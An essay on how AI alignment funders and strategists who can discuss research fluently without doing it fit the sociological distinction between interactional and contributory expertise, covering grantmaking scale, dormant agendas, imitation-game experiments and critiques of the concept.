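# Interactional and Contributory Expertise Among AI Alignment Funders and Strategists

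## Who decides what alignment research gets funded

AI alignment research is technical work on getting artificial intelligence systems to pursue the goals people intend, and to keep pursuing them as the systems grow more capable. It is part of AI safety, which also includes methods for monitoring and containing systems that may have the wrong goals. AI companies fund a good deal of this work themselves. Much of the rest depends on philanthropy, where a small group of grantmakers and strategists chooses which projects get money and people. Policy staff make similar choices for public programmes. Many of these decision-makers can hold a technical conversation with alignment researchers but could not do the researchers' job. Sociologists of science, who have long studied the gap between these two abilities, call the first interactional expertise and the second contributory expertise.

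### Agendas, live and dormant

Alignment researchers group their work into agendas, each a linked set of problems, methods and standards of progress that a group of researchers shares. Researchers on the debate agenda, for instance, have AI systems argue against each other, in the hope that a true claim is easier to defend convincingly than a false one. Researchers in agent foundations, a theoretical agenda, look for a mathematical account of how an ideal agent should reason and decide.

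Research agendas are loosely defined. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, suggests that similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators" may unite the work in an agenda. The survey divides the field into about 70 agendas, which vary greatly in size. It estimates that more than 500 full-time workers, most of them inside companies, routinely adjust models by correcting their output. Between one and ten test whether models can hide messages in ordinary text, so a few resignations could leave no one working on an agenda that small.

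An agenda becomes dormant when its written record survives but few or no people still work on it. Funders may have stopped paying, the host organisation may have changed its plans, or the researchers may have decided that the idea had failed. An outsider often cannot tell which applies. The survey's first edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, said in 2023 that the field had no common knowledge of "what is abandoned and why", and its lead author thought that the live agendas had changed completely in five years. Later editions list inactive agendas under the heading "Graveyard".

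Agent foundations nearly lost its home in this way. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, made the agenda its main focus in 2013 and turned to more engineering-heavy research between 2017 and 2020. It later put policy and communications first, as it explained in a strategy update. In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI reported that its leaders had considered redirecting the agent foundations team, or hosting it as an independent group, before deciding to part ways with it. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024), one of the team's researchers, wrote that August that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet secured a grant. Dealing with MIRI's decision, and then with applications, had taken up much of his research time.

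The agent foundations agenda survived, and Arb Research still listed ten outputs under it for the year to November 2025. Similarly, OpenAI's Superalignment team, which had set out to build an automated alignment researcher, broke up in 2024, but readers and compilers agreed in the comments on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) that other groups were continuing its agenda. Work on an agenda can continue after a team is lost if people elsewhere know how to do it.

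### Talking about the work and doing it

Some of what researchers know is tacit knowledge, which doesn't appear in their papers. People use it and pass it on through contact or practice, but nobody has fully written it down, and perhaps nobody could. For example, a researcher who has spent two years on a problem usually has a sense of which approaches look promising but go nowhere, and little of that gets published.

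Contributory expertise is the ability to do a field's work and add to it. Interactional expertise is fluency in the field's spoken technical language, acquired through long conversation with its practitioners. Practitioners normally have both. Harry Collins and Robert Evans, the sociologists who developed the distinction, call people who have only the fluency "special interactional experts".

Their everyday example is a sports coach who never played. After twenty years at the side of the court and in players' company, such a tennis coach can discuss a faulty serve in terms the player recognises, and may well suggest the change that fixes it, but could not hit the serve in a match. Collins and Evans (2015) describe this limit in *Expertise Revisited I*: "practice cannot be learned from conversation, only an understanding of practice".

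They argue that this understanding can be as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgements, a strong claim that they and others have tested experimentally. They also argue that peer review and the assessment of grant applications would be impossible without it, since a reviewer has rarely done exactly the work under review. *Expertise revisited II* (Collins, Evans and Weinel, 2016) therefore treats peer reviewers and committee members as primarily interactional experts, though it acknowledges that they clearly contribute to a field as well and that the border between the two kinds of expertise has been a problem from the start. On this account, it is ordinary for a grantmaker to talk fluently with alignment researchers without ever having done their research. AI safety is more unusual in how few such grantmakers it has and how much money each of them directs.

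### The grantmakers and their money

In March 2026 Julian Hazell, who had just left a grantmaking job at Coefficient Giving, estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants. Hazell's estimate rose to perhaps 70 to 90 when it included programme leaders, advisers and people in related roles. Hazell described this as a low-confidence estimate that took twenty minutes.

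Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, through their foundation Good Ventures. Luke Muehlhauser, one of Coefficient's managing directors, wrote in a May recruiting post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), that he expected about $1 billion of AI grants from Good Ventures in 2026, with more from other donors whom Coefficient advises. He wrote that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year and might move more than $100 million. For comparison, *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that Coefficient funds, puts all donations to AI safety in 2017 at around $9 million.

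Spending since May has kept to that forecast. In September, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reported commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and building up the field, and a total on course to pass $1 billion in 2026. August alone accounted for $352 million. The most recent count of the whole field is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), compiled by a small online funding platform and last updated on 1 November. Many of its figures are best guesses from public information. These are its seven largest funders:

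| Funder | Expected AI safety giving, 2026 | People involved |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | 43 grant staff on AI teams |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | 3 publicly named staff for AI resilience |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | 10 staff in its AI programme |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $100 million | about 11 staff |
| Astralis Foundation | $100 million | 12 staff |
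| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million | 12 part-time recommenders |
| Lightcone Commons | $45 million | 15 part-time evaluators |

Manifund's figures for 2026 total roughly $1.85 billion with six smaller funders added, though this counts some money twice because funders also give to one another. Coefficient accounts for more than half. It has 43 grant staff on its AI teams, which is already within Hazell's range for the entire world, so the worldwide number is probably above that range by now, although the two counts use slightly different definitions. At $1 billion a year, those 43 people direct about $23 million each.

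These totals also cover other work, such as policy, security and training programmes, so none of them shows funding for alignment research alone. But single grants for alignment research can be very large. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving, its biggest AI safety grant so far. Coefficient Giving has also shortened its grantmaking procedures. A typical grant now needs the active approval of only one person besides the investigator, so two people's understanding of a research area can determine whether a project in it is funded. A $10 million grant for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety went through twelve days after the first conversation.

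More money may be coming. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could together give $37 billion to $100 billion a year, across all causes, once both companies go public. Even a small fraction of that would be more than the current number of grant assessors could handle.

### Judging applications and choosing gaps

Grantmakers distinguish two ways of working. In passive grantmaking, somebody applies, and the grantmaker reads the proposal, investigates, and writes a recommendation for whoever approves the grant, often after asking for a different budget or attaching milestones. 80,000 Hours describes the evidence as a mixture of rules of thumb, gut feeling, talks with colleagues, the results of similar grants, and the views of neutral experts and people who have worked with the applicant. When the experts disagree, the grantmaker has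 to decide whom to trust.

A grantmaker who judges people well can do some of this work, because the applicant has already chosen the problem and the method and has good reason to explain why they matter.

Active grantmaking starts before anyone has applied. Muehlhauser describes it as identifying a critical gap, finding a strong founder for a project that would fill it, and helping the project start quickly. One of his examples is better technology for monitoring a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before an answer. With no applicant to make the case, the grantmaker has to judge which research is missing and would be worth having.

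That can be hard, because a gap can mean either that nobody has thought of the work or that people tried it and gave up. If they never published their reasons, only someone in touch with the researchers is likely to know.

Many funding calls fall between the two. When Open Philanthropy offered $40 million for technical safety research in 2025, it chose 21 research areas in advance and left researchers to write the proposals.

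Coefficient is moving towards active grantmaking. Muehlhauser says this is because the staff expect very powerful AI soon and have not received good applications for many of the gaps they see. Active grantmaking takes far more staff time per dollar, so they closed one of their open calls to make room for it. In September 2026 Coefficient launched Project Tailwind, which lists organisations Coefficient would like to exist and, according to Manifund, offers their founders from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

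Some people doubt that this takes rare skill, or that it works. In a reply to Muehlhauser's post, the writer Scott Alexander pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires people (sometimes Alexander himself) to investigate for a month or two and then allocate millions of dollars using common-sense judgement. Alexander argued that if this is easy, Coefficient should be able to do it too, and if it is hard, the Fund should stop. Muehlhauser answered that the Fund responds to applications, whereas most of the new staff time at Coefficient would go into strategy and active grantmaking, which need much more time and context. Another commenter, Aaron Scher, doubted active grantmaking too, writing that building up a field is usually very hard and that he had seen no evidence to justify confidence in funders' ability to do it.

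Scher's doubt seems fair on the public evidence. Muehlhauser reports "strong success" so far, but the post contains no count of failures. If the active model works, it gives grantmakers a say in what the research is about, so the limits of their knowledge matter more than when they mostly chose among proposals.

### Policy staff and strategists

Government policy staff also make such choices when they decide which topics a public research programme will fund. According to Manifund, AI Forge, a joint programme of the US defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, funds university work on interpretability (working out what a model is computing), control, robustness and assurance. To get this funding, a theorist in agent foundations would have to present the work as one of those four topics. In Britain, the AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund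 of more than £27 million to which companies and philanthropists also contribute.

Generalist strategists set priorities across many research areas without specialising in one. Some work inside funders. Coefficient Giving, for example, has a team that plans for the possibility of transformative AI within the next few years, and its conclusions bear on which slow-maturing research still looks worth starting. Others lead research organisations. MIRI's leaders were setting priorities of this kind when they parted with the agent foundations team.

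Some of these people have done alignment research. The evaluators at Lightcone Commons, for example, include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI. But Muehlhauser says that generalist grantmaking posts often suit people straight out of an undergraduate degree. For those who know an agenda only through conversation and reading, the important questions are whether they can judge the quality of the research, keep an agenda alive while few people or none are working on it, and restart it from what remains after its researchers have left.

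## Interactional expertise and how it is tested

People who know a research agenda only through conversation can't judge it well unless conversation conveys enough of what its researchers know. Collins and Evans think it can. Their case rests partly on philosophical argument and partly on experiments in which people try to pass as members of a group they don't belong to.

### Understanding a practice through its language

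The idea grew out of an argument about artificial intelligence. In 1967 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that computers would need bodies to be intelligent, because people come to understand the world by acting in it. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat answered with the case of Madeleine, a woman described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been blind and severely disabled from birth, yet she had become fully fluent through long conversations with her carers. Collins agreed with Lenat about Madeleine, and in the mid-1990s he began developing what Collins and Evans now call the separation principle.

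According to this principle, a community needs both practice and language, but an individual member needs only the language to understand the practice. The tennis coach who never played can rely on players' talk, but that talk would not exist if nobody had ever played. Collins often uses the example of a chair. People who are unable to sit know what a chair is because they live among people who sit on chairs and talk about them. "Understanding" here means only what shows in conversation or in answers to questions.

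Specialists depend on this kind of understanding too. In *Interactional Imogen*, Collins (2020) points out that gravitational-wave physics contains many specialties, and that each physicist practises only one or two and coordinates with the others by talking. A fluent outsider may therefore differ from any given physicist by as little as one practical skill. The same is probably true in alignment, where someone who trains models to debate will learn much about interpretability from colleagues. This is perhaps the best argument for the concept, because it shows that the outsider's situation is similar to that of specialists. But it assumes that practising one specialty gives a researcher no great advantage in understanding the others, which critics dispute.

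Collins and Evans (2016), in *A thousand words is worth a picture*, give an example of physical understanding that passed entirely through talk. Collins had visited TAMA, a gravitational-wave detector in Tokyo with unexplained noise. Many physicists blamed light scattering off the inside of the tube that carries the laser beam. Collins's host told him this was wrong because anyone could knock or shake the tube without affecting the output. Later, at a conference in Kyoto, Gary Sanders, the project manager of the American detector LIGO, repeated the explanation, and Collins talked him out of it by describing the experiment. Sanders had certainly not shaken the tube himself, and Collins cannot remember whether he had.

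### The strong interactional hypothesis

In their strong interactional hypothesis, Collins and Evans propose that someone with interactional expertise alone can, in principle, become so fluent that nobody could tell them from a practitioner "in any test involving language alone". They call this a bold conjecture, the philosopher Karl Popper's term for a claim that goes well beyond the evidence and invites attempts to refute it. They didn't really believe it themselves when they began testing it on blind people in 2007.

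The hypothesis is hard to refute, because an outsider who fails a test may not have spent long enough among the practitioners, and one who passes may have picked up a little practice along the way. Collins and Evans acknowledge both difficulties, and they now think the hypothesis needs some modification for people born with conditions that affect early brain development.

The hypothesis concerns the highest level that anyone could reach, so it doesn't show what level a particular person has reached. Even if it is true, a grantmaker who has talked to interpretability researchers for a year may be far below that highest level.

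### The imitation game

Collins and Evans test for interactional expertise with the imitation game, adapted from the parlour game on which Alan Turing based his test for machine intelligence. Three people who cannot see one another communicate in writing. The judge and the practitioner both belong to the group whose expertise is being tested. The practitioner answers naturally, and the pretender, who is not a member, answers as if he or she were.

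The judge makes up the questions, usually six to eight, and sees the two answers to each side by side. At the end the judge decides who is the practitioner and records how confident they are and why. If the pretenders are fluent, judges should do no better over many games than by guessing. Researchers then reverse the groups for comparison, so that the group that judged and answered naturally now has to pretend.

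Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006), in *Experiments with interactional expertise*, ran the imitation game with colour blindness and perfect pitch. Colour-blind people spend their lives hearing others talk about colour, whereas most people with normal colour vision have heard little about being colour-blind. Colour-blind people should therefore be better at passing as the other group, and judges could not tell them from people who see colour. The researchers attributed this to lifelong immersion in the language, an explanation reprinted in Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008).

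Perfect pitch, the ability to name a note on hearing it, is an opposite case. It is so rare that most people without it never learn how those who have it talk about music. Across the experiments, judges could identify pretenders who had not been immersed in the language of the group they were imitating.

These results are good evidence that immersion matters, but weaker evidence about technical fields, because talk about colour is part of everyday language and colour-blind adults have had decades to learn it.

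The later games with blind people were meant to find where the hypothesis failed. In one, a sighted judge asked how accurately a person could tell whether a tennis ball had touched the line or landed a millimetre or two outside it. The blind pretender replied that players are not usually level with the line, and that even a line judge could not see a one-millimetre gap. To Collins and Evans's surprise, blind people passed as sighted far better than sighted people passed as blind. But the blind participants had lost their sight in early childhood, so they had seen something of the world, and Collins and Evans say only that the experiment "gets close" to a perfect one.

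A separate study was less favourable. In *The Modified Imitation Game*, Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) asked eight blind and eight sighted people to describe how they would cross a street at traffic lights, once as themselves and once pretending to belong to the other group. Seven of the eight blind people had been blind from birth. Then 221 judges assessed the descriptions one at a time, without being able to ask questions.

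The researchers measured how well the judges separated genuine descriptions from pretence, on a scale where zero means guessing. Blind judges scored 0.94 at detecting sighted pretenders. Sighted judges scored 0.67 at detecting blind ones, though the researchers had predicted they would do no better than chance. Blind pretenders were harder to detect, which agrees with Collins and Evans, but a lifetime among sighted people had not made their pretence undetectable. This does not directly refute Collins and Evans, because a fixed description of one task is a different test from a conversation.

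The same study included 39 sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around, with an average of 13 years' experience. They scored 0.68 at telling blind people from sighted pretenders, against 0.44 for sighted people who rarely met anyone blind. That advantage is modest for people with so much experience, and it fell just short of statistical significance, so long professional contact may not make someone a good judge of what is genuine.

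### A sociologist among physicists

Collins's own position when he was tested was much closer to a grantmaker's. He first interviewed gravitational-wave physicists in 1972, and from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he spent more time with them than with other sociologists. He went to nearly every conference and workshop they held, and once argued at length with LIGO's director about sources of noise. He writes in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins 2016) that he still could not do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help to build the apparatus.

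In the first test, a gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions by email, and a second physicist and Collins each answered them. The organisers sent both sets of answers to nine more physicists, told them Collins had written one set, and asked which. Seven of the nine could not decide, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist. The journal *Nature* ran the story in July 2006, and UPI's *Faking it for physicists* (2006) reported that he had "fooled" the panel. Collins objects to any suggestion of a hoax because he answered from what he understood.

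The experiment was smaller than the number of judges suggests. All nine read the same seven pairs of answers, so it compared only one sociologist with one physicist.

Collins repeated the test in 2015 with more comparisons, after some years of less contact with the physicists. B. S. Sathyaprakash, a physicist at Cardiff, wrote eight new questions. One asked how a detector's sensitivity would change at different frequencies if its laser were ten times as powerful. Another asked whether analysts could separate two identical signals that arrived one second apart. Nine people answered: Collins, three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers or astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work. Markers saw all 72 answers in random order and scored each from one ("does not know GW physics") to four, so the highest possible total was 32.

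| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by two other social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| Other physicists in the department | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 |

The specialists placed Collins close to themselves and well above physicists outside the field at his own university. Those physicists had some familiarity with the subject. The one who did best had learned about it from seminars, popular articles, and papers read for peer-review and policy committees. The group averaged 2.4 points per answer, not far above the mark for "unconvincing". Collins, a sociologist, had learned more of the field's language from a decade of conversation than they had from scientific training and occasional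 contact with the field.

The last column of the table shows that social scientists with no connection to the subject gave everybody about the same score. They could not tell who knew the subject, which should concern anyone who has to choose an adviser. Collins also marked the answers, and he put the other three groups in the same order as the specialists did. He regards recognising a right answer as nearly as good a sign of understanding as producing one, and grantmakers need to recognise right answers more often than they need to produce them. However, the groups were tiny, and only one fluent outsider took part.

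### The ban on mathematics

The conditions of the first test also favoured Collins. The organisers banned mathematical questions. The judge asked no personal questions, such as who had supervised the contestant's doctorate. An editor removed obvious stylistic cues from the answers, and the panel had instructions to focus on substance.

The editing is easy to defend, because an answer about lasers can be correct even if it reads like a sociologist's. The ban is more of a problem. In their 2007 book *Rethinking Expertise*, Collins and Evans argued that physicists are doing neither mathematics nor experiments when they hold meetings, referee papers or judge grant proposals, and that many physicists hardly need mathematics at all. The reviewer in Physics World's *Spot the physicist* found this so unlikely that he asked an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who said that mathematics was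 central to his work. The reviewer also thought that a physicist from another field would referee a technical paper better than a sociologist who had passed the test, because experience with mathematics, instruments and data would matter more than knowing what the specialists talk about.

The 2015 scores don't settle that disagreement. They show that physicists in neighbouring fields were less fluent than Collins, but nobody asked him or them to find a mistake in a paper.

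For a mathematical alignment agenda, the ban on mathematical questions removes much of what a funder would want to know. In agent foundations, mathematics is both the practice and a large part of what researchers say to one another. A strategist might explain very well why theorists want an account of how an agent should assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, yet not notice that a proposed definition has a trivial solution or that a theorem depends on an assumption no real system could meet. An imitation game under Collins's rules would test only the explanation. Passing it would be better evidence that someone understands an experimental agenda, where much of the argument concerns what a result means and what else could have caused it.

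Immersion does not always produce interactional expertise. Collins once tried to learn the theory of amorphous semiconductors by spending time talking with its researchers, and he reports that he lacked the capacity to understand it.

Even so, fluency may be useful in a mathematical field. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte (2015), in *Bringing tacit knowledge back to contributory and interactional expertise*, repeat Collins's suggestion that he would be more likely than a partly trained graduate student to recognise a relevant problem in gravitational-wave physics, though perhaps not a relevant solution. The student knows the textbook techniques but hasn't yet absorbed the community's sense of what matters. If that carries over to agent foundations, a fluent funder could have a reasonable opinion on which questions deserve work, but would need a mathematician to say whether anyone had answered them.

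### Minimum standards

Collins and Evans do not require anyone to pass an imitation game. They accept that it may set an impossibly high standard, and most of their results describe groups rather than individuals. In *Expertise Revisited I* they suggest several questions for people who claim interactional expertise in a technical field. Could they pass the game, or at least imagine passing it under ideal conditions? If not, which questions would they fail to answer convincingly, and do those gaps undermine the judgements they want to make? A grantmaker could use this last question without running an experiment.

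Another question is how much time the person has spent in conversation with the core set, the small group of researchers whose work bears directly on the disputed question. Collins and Evans set no minimum and ask only that people state their own figure clearly. Their scale runs from the lifelong immersion of blind people among the sighted, through Collins's ten or so years with the physicists, to the one or two years of a more typical fieldworker.

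Collins and Evans also want any definition of interactional expertise to exclude some people. Their test case is the parents who believed that the MMR vaccine had caused their children's autism. These parents cared deeply about the subject and had watched their children closely, but they had not taken part in the researchers' conversations, and Collins and Evans hold that such involvement gives no authority on the technical question.

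The final standard is knowing, without being told, which publications the field takes seriously. The physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves with metal bars at room temperature, and controversy over the claim was at its height in 1972. In 1996 he and a colleague published a paper linking his early detections to gamma-ray bursts. Collins asked people in the field what they thought of it and found that he was the only person who had read it. Weber had so little credibility by then that the other physicists ignored the paper.

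An outsider could not have learned this from the text. Collins writes that it looks to outsiders like a potential Nobel-prize-winning contribution, and in 2015 he and his colleagues found that it still passed the automatic screening of the main preprint server for physics. He calls the skill that outsiders lack domain-specific discrimination, meaning the non-technical knowledge that experts use to judge one another. It comes from knowing the competence, biases and stakes of the people involved.

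In 1992 Weber also wrote to his representatives in Congress that his new theory made the far more expensive laser detectors a waste of money. Physicists knew how to treat the letter, but an official with only the letter to go on had no good way of judging it. Laser detectors made the first confirmed detection of gravitational waves in 2015.

This standard has a drawback for funders who look for neglected ideas, because it tests whether someone knows what a community believes about a paper, and communities are sometimes wrong. A funder who meets it can still at least tell work that nobody has noticed from work that the field has considered and dismissed.

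### Whether understanding requires practice

Dreyfus never accepted the separation principle. He held that individuals become experts through practice and, by Collins's account, even claimed that a sports coach must have played at the highest level to be any good. In *On interactional expertise*, Selinger and Mix (2004) also argued that Collins had misunderstood the role of the body. In later exchanges, Selinger and Dreyfus said that Madeleine was a poor example because she had a body with a front and a back and could extrapolate from what she had felt to what she had not.

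Collins's reply distinguishes the community from the individual, as he had already done in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (Collins, 2004). He argues that a language depends on the bodies of the people who speak it, but an individual can learn it without having the typical body. He also objects to the argument from extrapolation, because if people could extrapolate without limit from any practice to any other, there would be no specialists.

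Collins has since accepted, in his 2020 paper, that a learner needs the kind of brain that evolved along with human bodies, and that a computer might need senses of some sort. Madeleine's case is therefore less decisive against Dreyfus than Collins had thought. These concessions matter for machines and animals, but not for a human grantmaker, who has the usual brain and senses and lacks only the experience of doing the research.

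Rodrigo Ribeiro and Francisco Lima made a more practical objection in 2016. Ribeiro had been Collins and Evans's doctoral student and a co-author of the colour-blindness paper. He and Lima argued that how deeply people understand a practice depends on whether they have learned by talk alone, by talk while close to the work (which they called physical contiguity), or by doing it. They drew on studies of trainees and translators who had found it helpful to see the workplace. They said there was "not a single example" of interactional expertise gained by talk alone, and Collins himself had visited every major detector.

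Collins and Evans answer that seeing the work speeds up learning but is not necessary for it. They cite the blind participants, who could not have watched a tennis match as adults, and Francis Halzen, who directs a neutrino detector at the South Pole and had never been there. When Collins visited detector sites, he saw concrete covers, steel tubes and screens that he mostly could not read. In their view, the visits were useful because he could talk to the physicists there.

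The reply works well against the claim that practice is strictly necessary. The two sides are closer on what people should do, since Collins and Evans say that a fieldworker would be a fool to refuse a chance to join in the work. Even if a funder can learn through talk alone, sitting with a team while it runs an experiment, or attempting a small one, would probably teach them more in the same time.

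Ribeiro and Lima also pointed out that the imitation game depends on the judge. Colour-blind judges know the common misconceptions about colour blindness, such as that colour-blind people read traffic lights purely by position, so they can set traps for pretenders. Judges from the majority often don't know what to ask. Collins and Evans now agree that all three players affect the result, but add that the pretender must still give plausible answers. Even so, a pass is less impressive when the judge's questions were easy, and the same is true when researchers find a funder fluent after a few polite meetings.

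### How broad the concept should be

Other critics accept that interactional expertise exists but disagree about who has it. Selinger and Mix complained that Collins had put activists, sociologists, critics, journalists and some science administrators on the same level, which made the category less useful. Collins and Evans have since allowed for degrees of interactional expertise. They also regard the particular social skills of such people, such as translating between communities, as a reasonable subject for separate study.

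Mads Goddiksen argued in 2014 that the definitions were unclear. Goddiksen distinguished the ability to pass an imitation game from the ability to speak a community's language relatively well, and suggested that people could interact well with a community while attaching different meanings to some of its terms. Goddiksen also saw no reason in principle why people could not gain a basic form of the expertise by reading the primary literature, without any contact with its authors.

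Reyes-Galindo and Duarte concede that the concepts have changed over the years and that learners go through a stage of limited but useful competence. But they insist that full interactional expertise means sharing the community's meanings, which nobody acquires without immersion. People who only read can learn techniques and solve textbook problems, but they are much less able to tell which papers are relevant and which are out of date, because that knowledge belongs to the group. The Weber paper supports this point, though it leaves open how much of that knowledge a careful reader could pick up in a field whose members write down more of what they think of one another's work.

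Plaisance and Kennedy (2014), in *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise*, want a much wider concept. They would return to the standard in Collins and Evans's first paper on the subject, in 2002, which was only enough expertise "to interact interestingly" with practitioners and analyse their field sociologically. Research on problems such as climate change and epidemics needs knowledge from people who lack the usual credentials and whom scientists often overlook. Outsiders succeed in an imitation game by sounding like insiders, but Plaisance and Kennedy think that outsiders' value lies in their different perspective.

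Collins and Evans reply that the 2002 phrase described what a sociologist needs to study scientists, and that they never meant it as a qualification for joining in technical decisions. They warn against "interactional expertise lite", a version so loose that anyone with strong views on a subject could claim it. They say that outsiders who do improve research usually bring practical knowledge of their own. One of their examples is sheep farmers who knew things about sheep that the scientists advising them did not.

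The two sides use the concept for different purposes. Plaisance and Kennedy ask whom scientists should listen to, and a funder with a background in law or economics may well raise a useful question that alignment researchers had not considered. Collins and Evans ask whose technical judgement deserves trust. A funder who turns down a project because its method looks unpromising is making a technical judgement, which needs more support than an interesting conversation with the applicants.

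## What counts as contributing, and where funders and strategists stand

A funder who rejects a method may have read two papers about it or helped invent it. Placing funders between those extremes requires a stricter definition of contributing than the everyday one, which covers almost anyone connected with a research project.

### What contributory expertise requires

Collins, Evans and Weinel define contributory expertise as "the ability to contribute to an area of practical accomplishment". For Reyes-Galindo and Duarte, a contributory expert has mastered a domain's tacit knowledge and can competently take part in its practices. *Rethinking Expertise* required enough skill and tacit knowledge "to participate fully in an activity", according to a review in *American Scientist* (2008), and its model example was someone who can perform experiments in a specialised science.

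Plenty of useful help doesn't meet this standard. A laboratory cannot run without the driver who delivers its heating fuel, but Collins, Evans and Weinel don't count the driver as an expert in the laboratory's science. They say much the same of someone who solves equations to order, since that person can follow a formula without knowing what the scientists want it for. They think ordinary management, including decisions about how to spend money, probably belongs in the same category. So a grantmaker can be indispensable to a project without having any expertise in the research.

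The definition also doesn't require the work to do any good. In *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise* (2014), Goddiksen proposed that contributory experts should be able to advance their field. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte object that philosophers have never agreed on what scientific progress is, and that opponents in a scientific controversy often accuse one another of harming the field even though all are highly expert. Leaving progress out of the definition makes the concept easier to use in alignment, where researchers disagree about whether entire agendas are worth pursuing. A theorist in agent foundations is a contributory expert in agent foundations even if the agenda turns out to be a dead end.

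Goddiksen also suggested asking whether someone could earn authorship of a scientific paper. Duarte had found that, among scientists who study past climates, the technicians who wash sediment cores and prepare samples don't become authors. They can do this work without understanding the theory. The people who interpret the data need the field's language, and they do become authors. But Reyes-Galindo and Duarte point out that the managers of large projects might also qualify as authors, though their expertise is mainly interactional. Authorship therefore separates experts from helpers better than it separates practitioners from outsiders who are fluent in the field's language.

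### One field, many practices

Each gravitational-wave physicist practises only one or two specialties, so Collins (2016) concludes in *Studies of Expertise and Experience* that it is a mistake to speak of "the" practice of the field. In Collins's fractal model, specialties also sit inside one another. For example, gravitational-wave physicists include the people who build the detectors, and some of those people design the suspensions for the detectors' mirrors.

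Alignment researchers are likewise a large group with a partly shared language, and belonging to it is weak evidence of what a person can do. Someone who has spent five years on interpretability is a contributory expert in that field. The same person may be a special interactional expert in agent foundations, but only after spending enough time with the theorists to learn how they talk. Experience with one agenda can still help in judging another. Collins and Evans call this referred expertise, but they hold that using it for technical questions requires fluency in the second agenda.

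In the fractal model, any field can be divided further. Interpretability, for example, contains several methods that different people practise. For a grantmaker, the sensible level of division probably depends on the decision being made. Experience training any large model may be enough to recognise that a computing budget is too small. Having tried a similar method would help a grantmaker judge whether a new way of reading a model's internal activity is sound.

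### Experiments, proofs and prose

The boundary between the two kinds of expertise is easiest to see in experimental work. Many researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to test whether the model represents something such as the truth of a statement. An experienced researcher knows how to choose examples so that the probe doesn't learn an irrelevant cue, and gets suspicious when the score is too good. A fluent outsider can ask whether the team checked for such cues, but finding one the team missed usually takes someone who has built probes. As coding agents take over the programming, though, more of the researcher's job is choosing and interpreting experiments, and an outsider can take part in more of that work than of the programming.

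Few people would confuse talking about a theorem with proving it, even though proofs consist of symbols and sentences. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte compare solving problems at a blackboard to playing chess, a skill people can acquire through practice without much contact with a research community. But technique alone doesn't make someone a contributory expert either, since sociologists have found that even purely theoretical work takes immersion in a community.

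A mathematician who is new to agent foundations could therefore pick up the community's sense of what matters in a year or two of conversation, but a strategist who has followed the field for years would need long mathematical training to contribute to it.

Conceptual research is harder to classify. Conceptual researchers ask, for example, what it would mean for an AI system to accept correction, or whether training a system to be helpful could also give it aims of its own. They draw distinctions, invent cases and look for flaws in one another's arguments, mostly in ordinary prose. Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2024) concede in *Virtual diversity* that the boundary between interactional and contributory expertise "can be fuzzy" when the practice is itself conducted in language. Collins, Evans and Weinel had already failed to decide where literary criticism belongs. They called such cases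 philosophically irritating but doubted that they cause serious trouble in practice. They could cause trouble in alignment, because a strategist who counts as a practitioner has a much better claim to overrule the researchers than one who has only learned to talk like them.

### Whether arguing well is contributing

A strategist who can explain a conceptual agenda, raise good objections to it and answer other people's arguably already contributes to it. In an imitation game about mirror suspensions, the pretender talks about suspensions without building any, but in a game about a conceptual agenda the judge would ask for arguments, which are what the practitioners produce. If the strategist's objection leads researchers to abandon a definition, it has affected the research as much as many published papers do. Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo also accept that technical managers and sports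 coaches contribute through their fluency, because it lets them make judgements that other people can't.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Collins's 2000 argument with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO. Barish was about to build four-kilometre detectors based on a 40-metre prototype. He said the prototype had already reached the necessary noise level and the extra length would provide the rest of the sensitivity. Collins and Evans print part of the transcript and invite readers to work out what to say next. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of building up more laser light that the full-size detectors would need. It had not, and Barish agreed that a new configuration could bring new noise, but he regarded this as a matter of hard engineering work rather than a fundamental obstacle.

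Collins had made a relevant technical point to the head of the project. But he based it on the arguments of Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist, and he did not think his fluency entitled him to a say in technical decisions. On another occasion he tried to work out some principles of data analysis himself. This attempt led to a second heated argument with the physicists, and he and Evans now call it futile and perhaps misguided.

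A strategist can do well in a discussion in the same way, by knowing which of the researchers' arguments to use and when. In experimental work, the difference between the strategist and a researcher soon becomes clear, because only the researcher has results. The difference is harder to see in conceptual work, where both have written a few pages of good prose.

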